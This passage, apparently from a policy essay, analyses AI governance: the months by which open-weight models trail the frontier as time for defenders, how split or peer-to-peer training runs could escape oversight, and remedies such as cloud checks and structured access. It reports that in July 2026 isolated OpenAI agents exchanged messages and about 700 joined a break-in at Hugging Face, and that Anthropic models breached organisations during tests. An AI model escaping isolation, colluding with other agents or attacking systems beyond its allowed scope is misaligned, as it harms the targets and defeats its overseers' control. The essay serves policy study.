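Microsoft has published a score, and Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea, but a limit would work only if every leading developer accepted it. thezvi reports that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities and may be unable to publish its figures before 14 December because of rules that follow a stock-market listing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. The cap would apply before release, so it would hold wherever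 their models later ran. If they refused, closed companies that accepted the cap would give them time to catch up.

### The lag as time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues make the best case that society can live with the spread of AI capabilities. They describe a model's performance, p, as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the amount a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves f_h and better methods improve f_a. Reaching a fixed level of performance therefore costs less every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Their example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect.

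The largest developers benefit from both and have the biggest budgets, so they generally discover a new capability first. Smaller companies can afford it later, and eventually individuals can too, but by then the largest developers have better models. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". The developer can use this time to warn the government, and both can prepare defences.

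The basic version of this argument assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, so the critical period could last for years. With methods improving sixfold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, someone with $1,000 would have to wait about six and a half years to train a model as good as one that costs $1 billion to train today. Pilz and colleagues recognise that a developer can end this wait immediately by releasing a model's parameters. The length of the period then depends on the fastest developer willing to release them.

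In 2026, the best open-weight models were measured at four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. A capable model that runs on a gaming card may take several months more, but an attacker can rent a server and run the larger open-weight model in the meantime. The smaller model matters mainly to someone who wants to avoid a cloud company's checks.

Four to seven months is long enough to find serious flaws in widely used software, write the fixes and get them onto machines that update automatically. That is a short time for a hospital or factory that runs old equipment and can't easily switch it off. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a fix every two months. After four months, 25% are still exposed, and after seven months about 9%. If the defenders spend the first two months finding the flaw and writing the fix, the figures are 50% and 18%.

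Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Defenders therefore gain more from early access to a frontier model than from a public announcement. If they got the model two months before release, and the lag behind the released model stayed the same, they would have six to nine months to fix flaws instead of four to seven. Holding back the release might also slow other developers who learn from the model's output.

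The laws give governments some of the information they would need. A four-month period contains at least one of New York's quarterly reports on internal use, and may sometimes contain a second, depending on the deadlines. But a report could arrive when most of the period has passed. For the affected software makers to benefit fully, a developer that found a dangerous ability in its model would have to tell them at once.

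After the lag has passed, the largest developers can still help with defence because they have newer models and can run many more copies. This works best where a defender can fix a problem for everyone. Defence may be much harder in biology, where a very good model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such cases, Pilz and colleagues want governments to restrict the capability's spread early. They also warn that a developer who decides not to deploy an inherently uncontrollable model only delays the problem until someone else can build one.

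The argument therefore holds up reasonably well for software, provided that developers find the capability promptly and share what they know. The 2026 figures don't show whether defenders use the time. They also compare the best open-weight models with public frontier models, so a government or company with a secret model could have the capability earlier.

### Who can oversee pooled training

Running a training job across several data centres does little to weaken oversight if one company owns or rents them all. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies have enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even when the work is divided between sites. They describe fears that such runs will be hard to track as overstated. Governments can track large chip purchases, and the fibre needed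 to connect the sites is hard to hide.

Kryś and colleagues are more worried about "compute structuring", where someone splits a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. The total would still count under the law, but the authorities might not know about it. Methods such as DiLoCo make this easier because they let nodes exchange results less often. During the training of INTELLECT-1, the nodes did so only once every 38 minutes.

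Larger training runs are harder to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 30,000 H100 chips for a hundred days. If it were split across twelve cloud companies, each would supply 2,500 chips, an order it would notice even without knowing the purpose. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 250 chips from each company, which would stand out much less. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for groups of chips that exchange suspicious amounts of data with the same outside addresses. Cloud companies would have to share this information with one another, and a careful customer could disguise the pattern.

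A network with many owners raises a different problem, because there may be no single company to inspect or order to stop. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants would check one another's work, replace machines that left and combine the results without a central server. Kryś and colleagues found no training project that had achieved this by 2025. If one did, and also ran its model on the network, governments could no longer intervene at a data centre.

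Current projects are far from causing this problem at the frontier. Covenant 72B, the largest known run of its kind, used one-twentieth of the compute set by the European threshold and one two-hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold. If the compute used in such runs grew 20-fold a year again, as it did earlier, a run could reach the European threshold in one year and the American one in about 21 months. Pooled reinforcement learning could cause the problem sooner by adding capability to an existing open-weight model.

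The laws are also hard to apply to these networks. The RAISE Act applies to whoever trains a frontier model or initiates its training, which would probably include a start-up that organises the run. But the stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in total by 2025. Such a company would probably have only the basic duties, even if its training run exceeded the compute threshold. If a network had no organiser, the state would have nobody obvious to register or fine.

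### Privacy and control at the centre

Provider monitoring has drawbacks even when it works. The logs a company uses to find attackers can also contain its customers' medical questions, legal problems and business plans. A thief could steal those logs, and a court or government could demand them. The company can also suspend a legitimate researcher by mistake or under political pressure. People who run a model on their own device don't have to trust a provider to protect their data or to judge their use fairly.

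Dependence on a few companies is a wider concern. When a provider's servers fail, every business that relies on them loses the model at once. A provider can also raise its prices or withdraw a model that customers have built their work around. A downloaded copy keeps working in all of these cases. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to those who control AI. Privacy-preserving training could also let countries train a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad.

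Running models locally gives users more control over the models they already have, but they have little say over which models exist as long as a few companies train the best ones. Local models still limit how those companies can treat their customers, because a customer with a good enough alternative can leave.

Keeping a model in a data centre does not guarantee that its developer controls it, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured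 tests dating back to April.

These incidents happened on systems run by companies with large safety teams and the legal right to inspect their own models. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, central control allowed it to contain the agents and pause some of its training, which it could not have done for copies on thousands of private machines. But that control is of little use until someone notices a problem.

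Theft could also let people run a closed model locally. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of highly capable models. New York requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased parameters. If that protection fails, the thief can run the model without the provider's monitoring, possibly before anyone has prepared defences.

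### Remedies and their costs

The least disruptive remedy is probably to require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and to allow the companies to share warnings. This would help against hidden training runs and large-scale misuse of open-weight models, but customers would lose some confidentiality and honest ones would face delays. It would not affect people who own their hardware.

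Controls built into chips could reach further, for example by recording large training jobs. They would take years to spread through the world's stock of chips, and anyone who found a flaw in them might be able to disable other people's machines. Kryś and colleagues also propose export controls that focus more on memory and the links between chips in a server. Both matter for training at scale, but fast memory also makes laptops and gaming cards useful for local models, so a broad rule would hurt ordinary buyers.

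Developers could delay the release of a model's parameters, or give them only to approved researchers at first. Pilz and colleagues favour such "structured access" for advanced models because publication cannot be undone. A delay of a few months would give defenders more time and only modestly inconvenience users. A permanent restriction would deprive people of the privacy and independence that local models offer, and make outside research depend on the companies' permission. Either measure would achieve little if another developer, perhaps in another country, published an equally capable model.

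Society can also protect the targets of AI misuse and control access to the materials it requires. Software makers can fix flaws, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures work whether the model runs on a phone or in a data centre, and most would be useful even without AI. But they cost money, and some defences are intrusive. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might require someone to monitor their private messages.
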